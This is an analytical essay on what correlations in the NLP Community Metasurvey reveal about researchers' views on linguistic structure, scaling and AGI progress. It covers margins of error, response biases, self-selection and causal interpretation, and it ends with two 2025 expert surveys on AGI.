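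A related problem, which Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) explain in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, is that when answers have only a few levels, rank correlations may be unable to reach -1 or +1 however closely two questions are related. This hardly matters for linguistic structure and AGI progress, where phi could be as low as -0.87, but it matters a great deal for the scaling statement, which only 17% accepted. Even if everyone who accepted it had agreed that text-only models could understand language, phi would have been 0.44. The published correlation of +0.30 therefore represents a strong pattern. In yes-or-no terms, about 84% of those who thought scaling would be enough also thought that text-only models could understand language, compared with 44% of the rest.

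The limit of 0.28 also allows a wide gap in views on AGI progress between people who believed in scaling and everyone else. For example, 88% of those who believed in scaling could have seen recent work as a step towards AGI, compared with 51% of everyone else. For linguistic structure and inductive bias, the limit rules out a gap that wide because respondents split almost evenly on both.

### If the link runs through language understanding

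If views on linguistic structure and AGI progress were related only because both were related to views on language understanding, we would expect a correlation of -0.16 between them. This follows from measuring each set of ranks in units of its own standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ranks are. Someone one unit higher on the structure question is, on average, 0.38 units lower on the language-understanding question. Someone one unit lower on language understanding is, on average, 0.42 units lower on AGI progress. Multiplying -0.38 by 0.42 gives -0.16.

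Two different explanations predict the same correlation of -0.16, so even an exact match would not show which was right. People who think language needs explicit structure may conclude that text-only models cannot understand it, and so doubt that such models lead to AGI. Or people may first form a view of what language models can do, which then shapes their opinions about both structure and AGI.

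A correlation closer to -0.28 would mean that something else also linked the two views, possibly the belief described earlier that general intelligence requires structure that scaling cannot supply. This extra link could not have been strong, because even at the limit of -0.28, the partial correlation among people with the same view of language understanding would be only about -0.14.

The comparable figure for inductive bias is lower. The correlation between Q2-3 and language understanding was at most about 0.28 in absolute value. If language understanding were the only connection between Q2-3 and AGI progress, the correlation between Q2-3 and AGI progress would be at most about 0.12 (0.28 × 0.42). That is barely enough to be statistically significant, even though Q2-3 is the statement most directly about expert-designed biases.

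### How much could be due to chance

A different group of 327 researchers would have produced somewhat different correlations. *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) describes the most popular way to estimate the margin of error, Fisher's z-transformation. It converts the correlation *r* into *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 - *r*)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* - 3) for a 95% interval, and converts the results back. With 327 respondents, √(*n* - 3) is 18, so the margin on *z* is 0.109.

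The correlation of +0.42 between language understanding and AGI progress then has an interval from 0.33 to 0.51. The interval for language understanding and linguistic structure runs from -0.47 to -0.28. A correlation of -0.16 would have an interval from -0.26 to -0.05. The interval for a correlation of -0.11 would just reach zero, so 0.11 is the threshold for significance.

The limit of 0.28 applies only to the people who answered. If their correlation was -0.28, the interval would run from -0.38 to -0.18, so the correlation among all researchers who qualified for the survey could be somewhat stronger than -0.28.

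All of these intervals are approximate. Fisher's method assumes that both quantities are normally distributed, and answers on a five-level scale are not. Pohle and colleagues point out that the common formulas for rank correlations are also approximations, which earlier work had shown to be inaccurate. When many answers are tied, the correct margin depends on how the ties are distributed. Pohle and colleagues derived intervals that account for this, but applying them to the Metasurvey would require knowing how many people gave each pair of answers.

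Testing many pairs at once also makes some false alarms likely. At the 5% level, one in 20 unrelated pairs is expected to pass the test. Even if none of the 417 pairs from different sections were related, about 21 would be expected to pass the 0.11 threshold, most of them narrowly. The chance of a correlation of 0.28 or more arising by luck in a given pair is less than one in a million, so the 20 listed correlations are not flukes. However, a correlation of -0.16 picked out after looking through the whole chart might be due to chance.

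The usual remedy, the Bonferroni adjustment, divides the 5% by the number of tests. *The validation of (advanced) bibliometric indicators through peer assessments* (2012), which compared expert ratings of papers with citation measures, applied it to a set of Spearman correlations. Adjusting for all 417 pairs in the Metasurvey would raise the threshold from 0.11 to about 0.21. Adjusting for only the 16 pairs that combine a statement about scale and structure with one about AGI would raise it to about 0.16.

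The right threshold depends on whether one chose particular pairs of statements beforehand. Someone who set out to test the assumption that believers in built-in structure are more doubtful about AGI would have a good reason to compare only the linguistic-structure and inductive-bias statements with the AGI-progress statement. With those two tests, the threshold would be about 0.12.

The largest printed correlations are probably a little too large. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020), van Zwet and Cator proved that focusing on significant results leads to overestimates, more so in studies with less power, meaning less chance of detecting a real effect. Results that happen to exaggerate an effect are more likely to be significant and therefore to get attention (*A reckless guide to P-values*, 2019). Picking the top 20 out of 417 correlations leads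 to overestimates in a similar way.

A rough calculation suggests how much to correct for this. It assumes that the true correlations for the 417 pairs form a bell curve around zero. About 5% of the observed correlations were 0.28 or larger in size, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. Sampling error would account for about 15% of their variance, so the best estimate of each true correlation is about 15% smaller than the printed value. That would reduce +0.42 to +0.36 and -0.38 to -0.32. If language understanding alone linked linguistic structure to AGI progress, the expected correlation between them would then be about -0.11 instead of -0.16, and a survey of 327 people would detect a correlation that small only about half the time.

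## How wording, scale and sampling affect the correlation

The correlation between wanting structure and seeing progress towards AGI could have been misleading even with thousands of respondents instead of 327. The correlation also depends on how the Metasurvey worded its statements, how carefully people answered and who took part. Some of these factors would hide part of a real link, while others could exaggerate it or produce one where none exists.

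### Random error

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. Someone who barely leans towards thinking linguistic structure necessary might choose "weakly agree" one day and "weakly disagree" the next. That wavering has nothing to do with their view of AGI, so it dilutes any connection between their settled opinions. As Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, explain, independent random error always moves the expected correlation closer to zero. Charles Spearman showed this in 1904 and worked out a correction:

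corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

*Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* defines reliability as the proportion of observed variance that does not come from measurement error. It can be estimated by questioning the same people again a few weeks later and correlating the two sets of answers. The Metasurvey has no such estimates, so the reliabilities in the formula have to be assumed. If both statements had a reliability of 0.6, the formula would divide by 0.6 (the square root of 0.6 × 0.6), and an observed correlation of -0.20 would become -0.33. The table shows how much the corrected correlation depends on the assumed reliabilities.

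| Observed correlation | Both reliabilities 0.8 | Both 0.7 | Both 0.6 | Both 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.11 | -0.14 | -0.16 | -0.18 | -0.22 |
| -0.20 | -0.25 | -0.29 | -0.33 | -0.40 |
| -0.28 | -0.35 | -0.40 | -0.47 | -0.56 |

Studies of other subjects suggest that a reliability of 0.6 is a little low but not unreasonable. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports reliabilities of about 0.67 for single questions about how people rate their lives, asked again after 27 days on average. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* cites 0.72 for life satisfaction and 0.75 for self-esteem. *Test-retest reliability of health behavior items in the Community Health Survey* reports that people in a Korean health survey were more consistent about their habits than about their attitudes. NLP researchers may have firmer opinions about linguistic structure than most people have about their diet.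 But the Metasurvey's statements were long and technical, and the organizers told people the survey would take about 20 minutes, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each of the 32 opinions and 32 predictions. Michael and colleagues suspect that some respondents replaced a hard question with an easier one, such as whether AI will soon make things "very weird and different".

The correction is also unstable because it enlarges sampling error along with the correlation. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. If both measures had a reliability of 0.6, correcting an observed correlation of -0.16 would widen its 95% interval from [-0.26, -0.05] to [-0.43, -0.08].

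Random error in the language-understanding answers also pulls the earlier estimate of -0.16, for a link that runs only through language understanding, toward zero. It dilutes both of the correlations behind that estimate but does not affect the correlation between structure and AGI. If the answers had a reliability of 0.6, the expected correlation would be -0.16/0.6, or -0.27. That is just within the limit of 0.28, so language understanding could account for almost any negative correlation that the published tables allow.

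### Agreeing by habit

Spearman's correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Saccenti and colleagues show that an error common to both can inflate or deflate a correlation, and that collecting more data does not remove it. A well-known error of this kind in surveys is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

Survey researchers detect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, by giving some people a statement and others its negation. Without acquiescence, the share who agree with the statement would match the share who disagree with its negation, but the first is often larger. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, a study of Brazilian school students, found that the strength of this tendency varied considerably between students. It explains that these differences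 inflate correlations between items that point the same way and suppress correlations between opposite items.

A researcher who fits the usual assumption agrees with one of the Metasurvey's statements about structure and AGI progress and disagrees with the other. Respondents who tend to agree with any statement accept both, which weakens the negative correlation. For example, if a tenth of respondents agreed with everything, and the rest split evenly on each statement with a correlation of -0.28, the correlation across all respondents would be only -0.16.

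Probably fewer than a tenth of NLP researchers agree by habit when answering questions about their own field. Only 17% of those who took a side agreed that scaling would be enough, so the share who agreed with everything can't be much higher than that. Habitual agreement would also push correlations upward, yet the correlation between linguistic structure and language understanding was -0.38. Fourteen of the 20 largest published correlations are positive, which is consistent with some habitual agreement. But the choice of statements could equally explain this, since many of them criticise the field and the same critics would agree with them.

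A principal component analysis, which looks for sets of answers that vary together, provides another check. According to *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, acquiescence should produce a component in which agreement with any statement goes with agreement with all the others. The Metasurvey's largest component instead combines agreement that models could understand language with disagreement that linguistic structure is necessary. The next largest looks more like acquiescence, because the five statements that contribute most to it all do so through agreement. They include two that seem unlikely to go together, that recent work is a step towards AGI and that the carbon footprint of large models is a major concern. However, this component accounts for only 5.5% of the variation, and Michael and colleagues interpret it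 as concern about fast progress.

Negated statements would have shown how much habitual agreement affected the correlation. If half the respondents had judged whether linguistic structure will *not* be necessary, their expected correlation with AGI progress would have been positive, and habitual agreement would have exaggerated it. In the example where a tenth of respondents agree habitually, the correlation for that half would be +0.35. Averaging its size with the 0.16 from the original wording gives 0.25, close to the 0.28 among people who read the statements properly.

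Michael and colleagues considered this method but rejected it because random variation in wording would have complicated the analysis. They also thought that the people who disagree with a statement might not be exactly the people who agree with its negation. Instead, they tried to avoid leading questions by asking pilot testers whether any statements were leading or made unnecessary assumptions. The testers included some groups that worked more on AI ethics and others that worked more on machine learning. These steps probably improved the wording, but they don't measure how many people agreed out of habit.

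### Undefined terms and weak answers

If the meanings respondents gave to "AGI" were unrelated to their views on structure, variation in those meanings would act like random error and weaken the correlation. But researchers who care about grammar might also have a more demanding idea of general intelligence, such as one that requires learning a language from as few sentences as a child hears. They would then see less progress towards AGI than colleagues with the same expectations of future systems, which would strengthen the negative correlation.

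Other phrases are also open to interpretation. The statement on AGI progress gives reinforcement learning as an example of recent work alongside language modelling, so a respondent could agree because of game-playing programs while thinking little of language models. The inductive-bias statement lists "cognitively-inspired computational primitives" among its examples. A respondent who counts attention, a central component of today's language models, as one of these could agree with the statement and still be enthusiastic about scaling. Both readings would weaken the expected negative correlation.

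Respondents' comments show that people read some statements very differently. When asked whether AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, some said the idea was ridiculous because nobody would hand an AI the "big red button". Others imagined an AI that supplied one minor warning signal and made a mistake at a tense moment. In the section on language understanding, many respondents complained that the lack of a definition made the statements harder to answer, yet only 3–5% called any of them ill-posed. Most people evidently chose a meaning and answered, so the low percentage doesn't show that they all chose the same meaning.

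In discussing the survey's limitations, Michael and colleagues warn that their results probably include many people who do not strongly hold the opinions they reported. The Spearman calculation gives these people's answers a lot of influence. Suppose that 60 of the 327 respondents disagree with a statement, 95 weakly disagree, 20 take no side, 95 weakly agree and 57 agree. The average ranks of the two weak groups are then 115 apart, while those of "weakly agree" and "agree" are only 76 apart. Two people who lean slightly in opposite directions can therefore count as further apart than a weak supporter and a convinced one. If hesitant people choose a side almost arbitrarily, this moves the correlation towards zero.

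The wording may also have led people to express something other than their beliefs. Michael and colleagues advise treating the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". A respondent may agree with a statement to challenge the received wisdom or to show support for a camp they identify with. Someone who wanted to challenge what seemed a widespread faith in scaling could have both endorsed linguistic structure and denied that large models are a step towards AGI. If many people did this, the measured negative correlation would be stronger than the one between their actual beliefs.

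Michael and colleagues argue that such problems should affect people's predictions about the field as much as their own answers, so comparing the two is still meaningful. This argument holds for two responses to the same statement but not for a correlation between different statements, because people may signal more on one statement than on the other.

### Who was missing

The sample overrepresented the United States, where 58% of respondents lived, compared with 35% of ACL members in 2021. It underrepresented Asia and the Pacific, with 8% of respondents compared with 26% of members. Academics made up 73% of respondents, but their true share of active NLP authors is unknown. Michael and colleagues report that 37% of respondents heard about the survey through Twitter, and they suspected that Twitter and their own personal networks caused much of the geographic imbalance. They also emailed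 568 of the most prolific authors and advertised on the Chinese platform WeChat, but still received few answers from Asia.

An unbalanced sample can give the wrong percentages but roughly the right correlation between views of inductive bias and expectations about AGI. The correlation changes if the two are related differently among the researchers missing from the sample, or if those researchers hold more extreme views.

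Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, use body measurements to illustrate how losing the extremes affects a correlation. Waist size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.82 in one group of people. When Bland and Altman divided the group into four bands by body mass index, the correlation was smaller in every band, because people within a band differed less from one another.

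A survey that leaves out researchers with extreme views can find a weaker correlation between opinions. Suppose every AI researcher is scored on support for structure and on belief in progress towards AGI, both sets of scores have a variance of 1, and their correlation is -0.40. Views on structure then account for 0.16 of the variance in the AGI scores (0.40 squared), and other influences account for the remaining 0.84. If the survey leaves out researchers with extreme views on structure, so that the standard deviation on that scale falls to 0.6 and the variance to 0.36, views on structure contribute only 0.16 × 0.36, or 0.058, while other influences still contribute 0.84. The share due to structure is then 0.058/0.898, or 6.4%, so the correlation is -0.25. A given difference over structure still goes with the same average difference over AGI, but the correlation is weaker because the remaining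 researchers differ less over structure.

The Metasurvey probably left out many people at both extremes, because its results cover only authors with recent papers at ACL venues. Staff at laboratories that aim to build AGI often publish elsewhere or not at all, and most theoretical linguists publish in linguistics journals. Among respondents, 89% said their jobs were publication-oriented, and 17% listed linguistic theory and cognitive modelling among their subfields. This 17% were linguistically minded NLP researchers, who may be more open to large models than linguists in general.

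Respondents were already almost evenly divided on both statements, so adding the missing people would not make the yes-or-no split much more even. It could still change how the answers combine. In the earlier example, the correlation among 100 researchers was -0.20. Suppose 25 staff from AGI laboratories and 25 theoretical linguists are added. Of the laboratory staff, 20 reject structure and see progress, and five accept both statements. Of the linguists, 20 want structure and see no progress, and five reject both statements. The correlation among all 150 people is then -0.33.

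Part of that larger correlation might only reflect differences between the professions. Bland and Altman mention that shoe size can correlate with spelling ability among schoolchildren of different ages, although neither affects the other. They also stress that a correlation is specific to the population in which it was measured. The Metasurvey's result can therefore describe active NLP authors despite its restricted range, but it would be an error to apply it to everyone who argues about AGI.

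### Who chose to answer

About 95% of the target group did not take part, and their reasons matter as much as their number. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem using two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but someone who hears the bell and sees one tail knows that the other coin must be heads. The results are therefore negatively correlated among the tosses that ring the bell.

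Differences in response rates can create a correlation between unrelated views. Suppose one view about structure and another about AGI progress are unrelated, and half of researchers hold each. If 6% of those who hold at least one of the views answer the survey, but only 3% of those who hold neither, the respondents' answers will have a correlation of -0.17. That is about as large as the correlation one might expect the Metasurvey to find.

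Self-selection can also hide a correlation. The next table again uses 100 typical researchers, with a true correlation of -0.20 between the view that structure is necessary and the view that AI is getting closer to AGI. Only who responds is different.

| Response rates | Correlation among respondents |
|---|---|
| 5% of everyone | -0.20 |
| 6% of those who think structure necessary, 3% of the rest | -0.19 |
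| 6% of those who hold exactly one of the two views, 4% of the rest | -0.38 |
| 4% of those who hold exactly one of the two views, 6% of the rest | 0 |

The correlation would hardly change if supporters of structure were twice as likely to answer as everyone else. It would change if particular combinations of views made people more likely to respond, and a difference of two percentage points is enough to double the correlation or remove it. Recruitment through Twitter might have exaggerated the correlation by attracting people who follow the public arguments and hold one of the familiar pairs of views. But researchers with those views may also have been tired of the argument and ignored the survey. Nobody has data on the views of those who didn't respond.

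This kind of distortion also occurs in real data. Munafò and colleagues compared a British study of parents and children with a smaller group selected from it because they had DNA samples from several ages. A genetic score for smoking had no clear association with whether the mother had a degree among 7,046 participants in the full study, but among 791 in the smaller group, a higher score was associated with a greater chance that she had one.

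Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. Michael and colleagues decided against this for three reasons. They had no reliable figures for the make-up of their target population, and using ACL membership as a substitute could have introduced a new bias. Some groups were so small that extra weight would mainly have amplified noise. The few people who answered from an underrepresented region were probably not typical of researchers there.

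The figures for Asia and the Pacific show how serious the second and third problems are. Matching the region's share of ACL membership would have meant counting each of its roughly 26 respondents about three times. In a group of 26, a correlation of -0.16 has a 95% interval from about -0.52 to +0.24, so their answers provide very little evidence about how views on structure and AGI are related in the region. Weighting also would not have corrected for self-selection, since the extra weight would have gone to the same volunteers.

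## Other beliefs and background traits behind the association

Even if researchers who think built-in structure is necessary really are a little more doubtful about progress towards AGI, neither view necessarily caused the other. A third opinion might influence both, or the link might come from a researcher's training, country or colleagues. The Metasurvey's other questions make it possible to check some of these explanations.

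### Opinions that vary together

A correlation compares answers to two questions, while principal component analysis examines the answers to all of them at once. It treats each respondent as a point on a chart with one axis for each question. The first component is the straight line through these points along which respondents differ most. A respondent's position on that line is a weighted sum of their answers, and the weights, called loadings, show how much each question contributes. Each later component is the line at right angles to all the earlier ones that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences.

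Michael and colleagues coded the answers from -1 for "disagree" to +1 for "agree", with 0 for anyone who took no side. They added background facts, such as gender and country, as zeros and ones, for a total of 101 features per person. The table shows the first two components under their informal names. It gives the size of each loading, with statements reworded where necessary so that the views in each column go together.

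| "Scaling Maximalism" (11.7% of the variance) | Loading | "Concern about Fast Progress" (5.5% of the variance) | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 0.36 | Understanding AGI should be a priority | 0.48 |
| A model that also learns from images or other data could understand language | 0.29 | Recent work is a step towards AGI | 0.38 |
| The carbon footprint of large models isn't a major concern | 0.29 | Releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 0.28 |
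| The field doesn't focus too much on scale | 0.28 | The carbon footprint of large models is a major concern | 0.26 |
| Linguistic structure isn't necessary | 0.26 | Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is plausible | 0.24 |

Views on linguistic structure feature in the first component and views on AGI progress in the second. The method constructs the components so that people's positions on them are uncorrelated, but the two views themselves may still be correlated, because every question has a loading on every component. The published table gives only the five largest loadings for each. The squares of a component's loadings add up to 1, so the five listed statements make up about 44% of the first component and 58% of the second. AGI progress could have a loading of up to 0.26 on the first component without appearing in the table, and linguistic structure could have a loading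 of up to 0.24 on the second.

The published correlations suggest that AGI progress contributes to the first component. Seven of them are between two statements in the first column of the table, and on average they are about four times the product of the two loadings. If the same multiple holds for the correlation of +0.42 between AGI progress and language understanding, their loadings must account for about 0.105. The second component explains less than half as much variance as the first and can contribute at most 0.043 of this. Unless later components contribute the rest, AGI progress must have a loading of at least 0.17 on the first component.

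With a loading between 0.17 and 0.26, the first component alone would produce a correlation of about -0.18 to -0.27 between linguistic structure and AGI progress. The second component could strengthen that correlation or cancel most of it, depending on the unpublished loading of linguistic structure. By this rough calculation, the separate columns are compatible with either a negative correlation close to the limit of 0.28 or almost no correlation.

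The first eight components explain 41.1% of the variance, and it takes another 26 to reach 80%. Michael and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to divide researchers into a few opposing camps without missing much of the disagreement within each camp. Careless answers and the many background facts would also spread the variance across more components, so the 11.7% figure probably understates how strongly opinions about large models are correlated.

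### Optimists and pessimists about language models

Respondents who thought that a text-only model could understand language also tended to see more progress towards AGI and less need for linguistic structure. They were less likely to say that the field focuses too much on scale (-0.35) or that it should make more use of other disciplines (-0.30). From this pattern, Michael and colleagues infer two positions, which they call "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" (LM stands for language model). An optimist thinks that scaling up could solve most NLP problems and might lead to AGI. A pessimist thinks that the field gives scale too much priority, that AGI is less likely, and that researchers should look for ideas in linguistics, cognitive science and similar fields.

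They add that individuals do not divide cleanly into these camps, and the agreement rates support this. About 51% of respondents thought a text-only model could understand language, but only 17% thought scaling would be enough to solve any important problem, so at most a third of the first group held both views. While 57% saw recent large-scale work as a significant step towards AGI, 72% said the field focuses too much on scale. Ignoring the few who took no side, at least 29% must have said both, which is about half of those who saw progress towards AGI.

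Researchers can consistently believe that scaling works and that the field puts too much effort into it. They may also object to scale for reasons unrelated to what large models can do. The strongest published correlation in the survey, +0.43, was between thinking that the field focuses too much on scale and thinking that private companies have too much influence over it. Michael and colleagues suggest that some researchers see industry's influence as a problem partly because companies lead the work that needs the most computing power. Those researchers could still expect the companies to succeed.

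### Gender, country and sector

Among women, 65% thought linguistic structure was necessary, compared with 42% of men. Men were more likely than women to say that a text-only model could understand language (58% against 37%), and respondents in the United States were more likely to say so than those in Europe (61% against 31%). If women were also more doubtful about AGI, the belief that structure is necessary would correlate negatively with seeing progress towards AGI, even if the two views were unrelated within each gender.

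Multiplying the trait's correlations with the two views shows how large that correlation could be, as with language understanding earlier. Being a woman had a correlation of +0.19 with thinking linguistic structure is necessary. Its correlation with seeing progress towards AGI is at most 0.19, because it is missing from the published list of the ten largest correlations for background traits, which stops at 0.19. Gender alone could therefore produce a correlation of at most 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.04, between the two views.

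Country could also explain only a small part of the association. Living in the United States had a correlation of +0.22 with thinking that a text-only model could understand language, but at most 0.19 with either of the two views, so it could again contribute at most about 0.04 to the correlation between them. If the correlation between wanting structure and seeing progress were -0.16, removing the effect of such a trait would leave about -0.13. Producing the full -0.16 would take four or five unrelated traits, all as influential as the list allows and all contributing in the same direction. Random error in the answers doesn't change this comparison, since it shrinks the trait's contribution and the correlation itself by the same factor.

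A gap of 23 percentage points can have such a small effect because opinions vary so much within each group. Men also outnumbered women by 218 to 81, so most of the people who thought linguistic structure necessary were men (roughly 90, compared with 50 women), even though men were less likely to hold that view.

The strongest correlation for any background trait in the list was -0.25, between working in industry and thinking that private companies have too much influence. In industry, 58% of respondents thought so, compared with 82% in academia. That statement doesn't mention structure or AGI, and working in industry had no correlation above 0.19 with the statements that do.

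Background traits are also nearly absent from the leading principal components. Michael and colleagues point out that the only exception is having more than 20 publications, which features in the fourth component, "Jaded Empiricism", a component that explains 4.0% of the variance. That absence is partly due to the coding. A fact recorded as 0 or 1 can have a variance of at most 0.25, while an opinion recorded from -1 to +1 can have a variance of up to 1, so the analysis gives opinions more weight. The correlations don't depend on units, so they are better evidence that the traits matter little.

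The limit of 0.19 may not apply to training in linguistics, because the published chart of correlations between traits and opinions has no rows for the subfields respondents listed. Linguists spend years finding structure in language, so they may be slower to believe that a system can do without it. But to produce a correlation of -0.16 by itself, this training would need a correlation of about 0.4 in size with each view, which is almost as strong as the strongest published correlation between any two opinions.

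### Four causal accounts

The traits in the published list can explain only a little of the association, so most of it probably comes from how researchers' opinions affect one another or from the people around them. At least four explanations are consistent with the evidence.

People's views on structure may shape their views on AGI, as is usually assumed. Someone who thinks intelligence needs grammars or symbolic rules will see a system without them as a detour on the way to AGI.

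Researchers' beliefs about AGI could also shape their views on structure. Today's large models have little structure that experts designed for language, so someone already convinced that these models are most of the way to AGI has to conclude that such structure was not necessary.

A researcher's judgement about current language models might shape both views. Someone who tests a new model and is impressed may decide that it needs no built-in grammar and that AGI is closer, without deriving either conclusion from the other.

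Finally, researchers may adopt a package of views from colleagues they trust. In that case the views need no logical connection at all.

| Account | Among people with the same view of language models | When people change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Views on structure shape views on AGI | The association remains, unless the influence runs through the view of language models | A new view of structure comes first |
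| Views on AGI shape views on structure | The association remains, with the same exception | A new view of AGI comes first |
| A judgement about current models shapes both | The association disappears | Both views change after the judgement does |
| People adopt the package of a camp | The association weakens but remains, and extends to unrelated issues | Views follow those of trusted colleagues |

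Responses to the statement on expert-designed biases give little support to the first account, that a general belief in built-in structure makes people doubt AGI. If that were so, we would expect agreement with this statement to correlate with other doubts about large models at least as strongly as agreement with the statement on linguistic structure does. But as shown earlier, it correlated less strongly with views on language understanding. Something about language or linguistics in particular seems to be involved, though this is only indirect evidence about views on AGI.

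Language understanding has the largest loading on the first component, which fits the account based on a judgement of current models. If that judgement were the only link between structure and AGI progress, their correlation would be the -0.16 calculated earlier. However, the language-understanding statement is a poor measure of what people thought of the models they had. It concerns whether some text-only model could understand language "given enough data and computational resources", and someone unimpressed by GPT-3 could agree with that.

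A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), did ask about current systems. It questioned 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, linguistics, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 29% agreed that current systems based on large language models were intelligent. The 16.2% who named building intelligent systems as one of their research goals were more likely to agree.

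Different definitions of intelligence don't obviously explain the disagreement, because Højer and colleagues found that researchers in different areas chose much the same criteria for it, above all generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. Researchers' judgements of today's models are therefore associated with their other commitments, but the direction of influence is unclear. Being impressed by the models may lead people to adopt the goal of building intelligence, or having that goal may make them easier to impress. The direction is also unclear for the link between researchers' views on structure and their expectations about AGI.

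#### How unrelated views can become a package

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) uses a simulation to show that even people who weigh evidence and try to find the truth can end up doing something like adopting a set of views from their friends. The simulated agents face two unrelated problems. In each, they choose between an action known to succeed half the time and a newer one that is slightly better, though they don't know that it is. Agents try whichever action they think is better, share their results with everyone, and update their beliefs according to the rules of probability. But they discount results from agents whose beliefs about the two problems differ from their own, and they discount them more when the difference is greater.

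In one version, half the agents started out certain that the newer action was better in the first problem, and the other half were certain that it was worse. When the group also split over the second problem, that split followed the first more closely than when agents judged each problem separately. Only the agents' trust in one another connected the two problems. Which opinions ended up together was partly accidental, so Weatherall and O'Connor treated correlations of -1 and +1 as equally strong signs of factions. When mistrust was very strong, the agents broke into four factions, one for each combination of beliefs, and the correlation fell, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that there are no factions.

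Weatherall and O'Connor intended the model to show that factions could form this way, not that they usually do. NLP researchers differ from the model's agents in important ways. For example, many researchers chose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree", whereas the agents end up in stable, opposed groups. The model still suggests a test. If researchers adopt opinions in packages, their opinions about AI should correlate with opinions that have no logical bearing on them.

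The carbon footprint of large models looks like such a case. It has nothing to do with whether a model can understand language, yet people who thought that models trained on images and other data could understand language were less likely to call the footprint a major concern (-0.28). People may adopt these views as a package, but a low opinion of large models could also lead to both answers, since someone who thinks the models achieve little has less reason to excuse the energy they use. In the second component, concern about the carbon footprint goes with belief in progress towards AGI, which also counts against a single ready-made package.

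#### Why one survey cannot choose between them

A correlation has no direction, so the one between views on structure and AGI would be the same if the influence ran the other way. Adding more questions to the survey is of limited help, because *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) proves that standard models of three different explanations for correlated yes-or-no answers are mathematically equivalent. The first explanation is that a hidden common cause affects all the answers, and the second is that the answers influence one another. The third is that the answers are independent in the population but affect who ends up in the data, as in the self-selection described earlier.

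Part of the proof rests on an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac used:

e^(*a*²) = (1/√π) ∫ e^(2*at* - *t*²) d*t*

Here the integral runs over all values of *t*, each answer is coded as +1 or -1, and *a* is proportional to the sum of one person's answers. In a simple model of mutual influence, the probability of a set of answers depends on the left-hand side. The square makes matching answers more likely, as they would be if each answer influenced the others. On the right-hand side, *a* is not squared, so for any fixed value of the hidden quantity *t*, each answer depends only on *t* and not on the other answers, as it would if *t* were a common cause. The two models assign the same probability to any given set of answers, so no number of respondents could show which was right. Kruis and Maris extended the result to models in which some pairs of answers are more closely linked than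 others, with several hidden causes instead of one.

Deciding between these accounts requires another kind of evidence. Surveying the same researchers again after a year or two would show which views tend to change first. An experiment could give a random half of the participants new evidence that networks can learn grammar from ordinary text, then ask everyone about AGI. A difference between the two halves would mean that views on structure influence views on AGI, at least in part.

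The camp account also predicts that the association may differ, or even reverse, between communities that have little contact. Michael and colleagues mention research that found a significant disconnect in citations between American and Chinese machine-learning researchers, so China would be a good place to test this. But only 3% of the Metasurvey's respondents, about ten people, lived there.

It would be easier to compare respondents who follow the field's arguments closely with those who don't. Of the 327 respondents, 58 said they routinely posted about NLP on Twitter, and 69 rarely or never did. If people pick up sets of views from Twitter, the association should be stronger among the regular posters. With groups this small, however, the two correlations would have to differ by about 0.35 for the difference to be statistically significant.

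## Two 2025 surveys on whether current methods can reach AGI

Two surveys published in 2025 asked researchers directly whether current methods will fall short of AGI. The Metasurvey had asked this only indirectly, through statements about scaling in NLP and about recent progress. One of the 2025 surveys also included a question related to how far away AGI is, and the other included one about symbolic techniques.

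### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 people he had invited by email. Most invitees had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but about 100 were doctoral students and about 20 were LinkedIn connections. Most of the AI safety researchers who answered had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported the project.

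Field defined AGI for all respondents as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), whatever else it can do. This removes some of the ambiguity left by the Metasurvey. The definition is also demanding, since a system could do most office work and still not qualify.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews about risk. Of those who answered, 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". The remaining 73% and 58% include neutral ratings as well as disagreement. The table gives the average ratings.

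| Group | Existing paradigms can produce AGI | AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 3.57 | 1.86 |
| Academics | 2.40 | 3.18 |
| Industry | 2.29 | 2.93 |
| Everyone | 2.54 | 2.98 |

Safety researchers had the most confidence in existing paradigms and were the least likely to call AGI too far away, as one would expect if people who doubt current methods also expect AGI later. Industry respondents didn't fit this pattern, because they had slightly less confidence in the paradigms than academics did but were also less likely to call AGI too far away.

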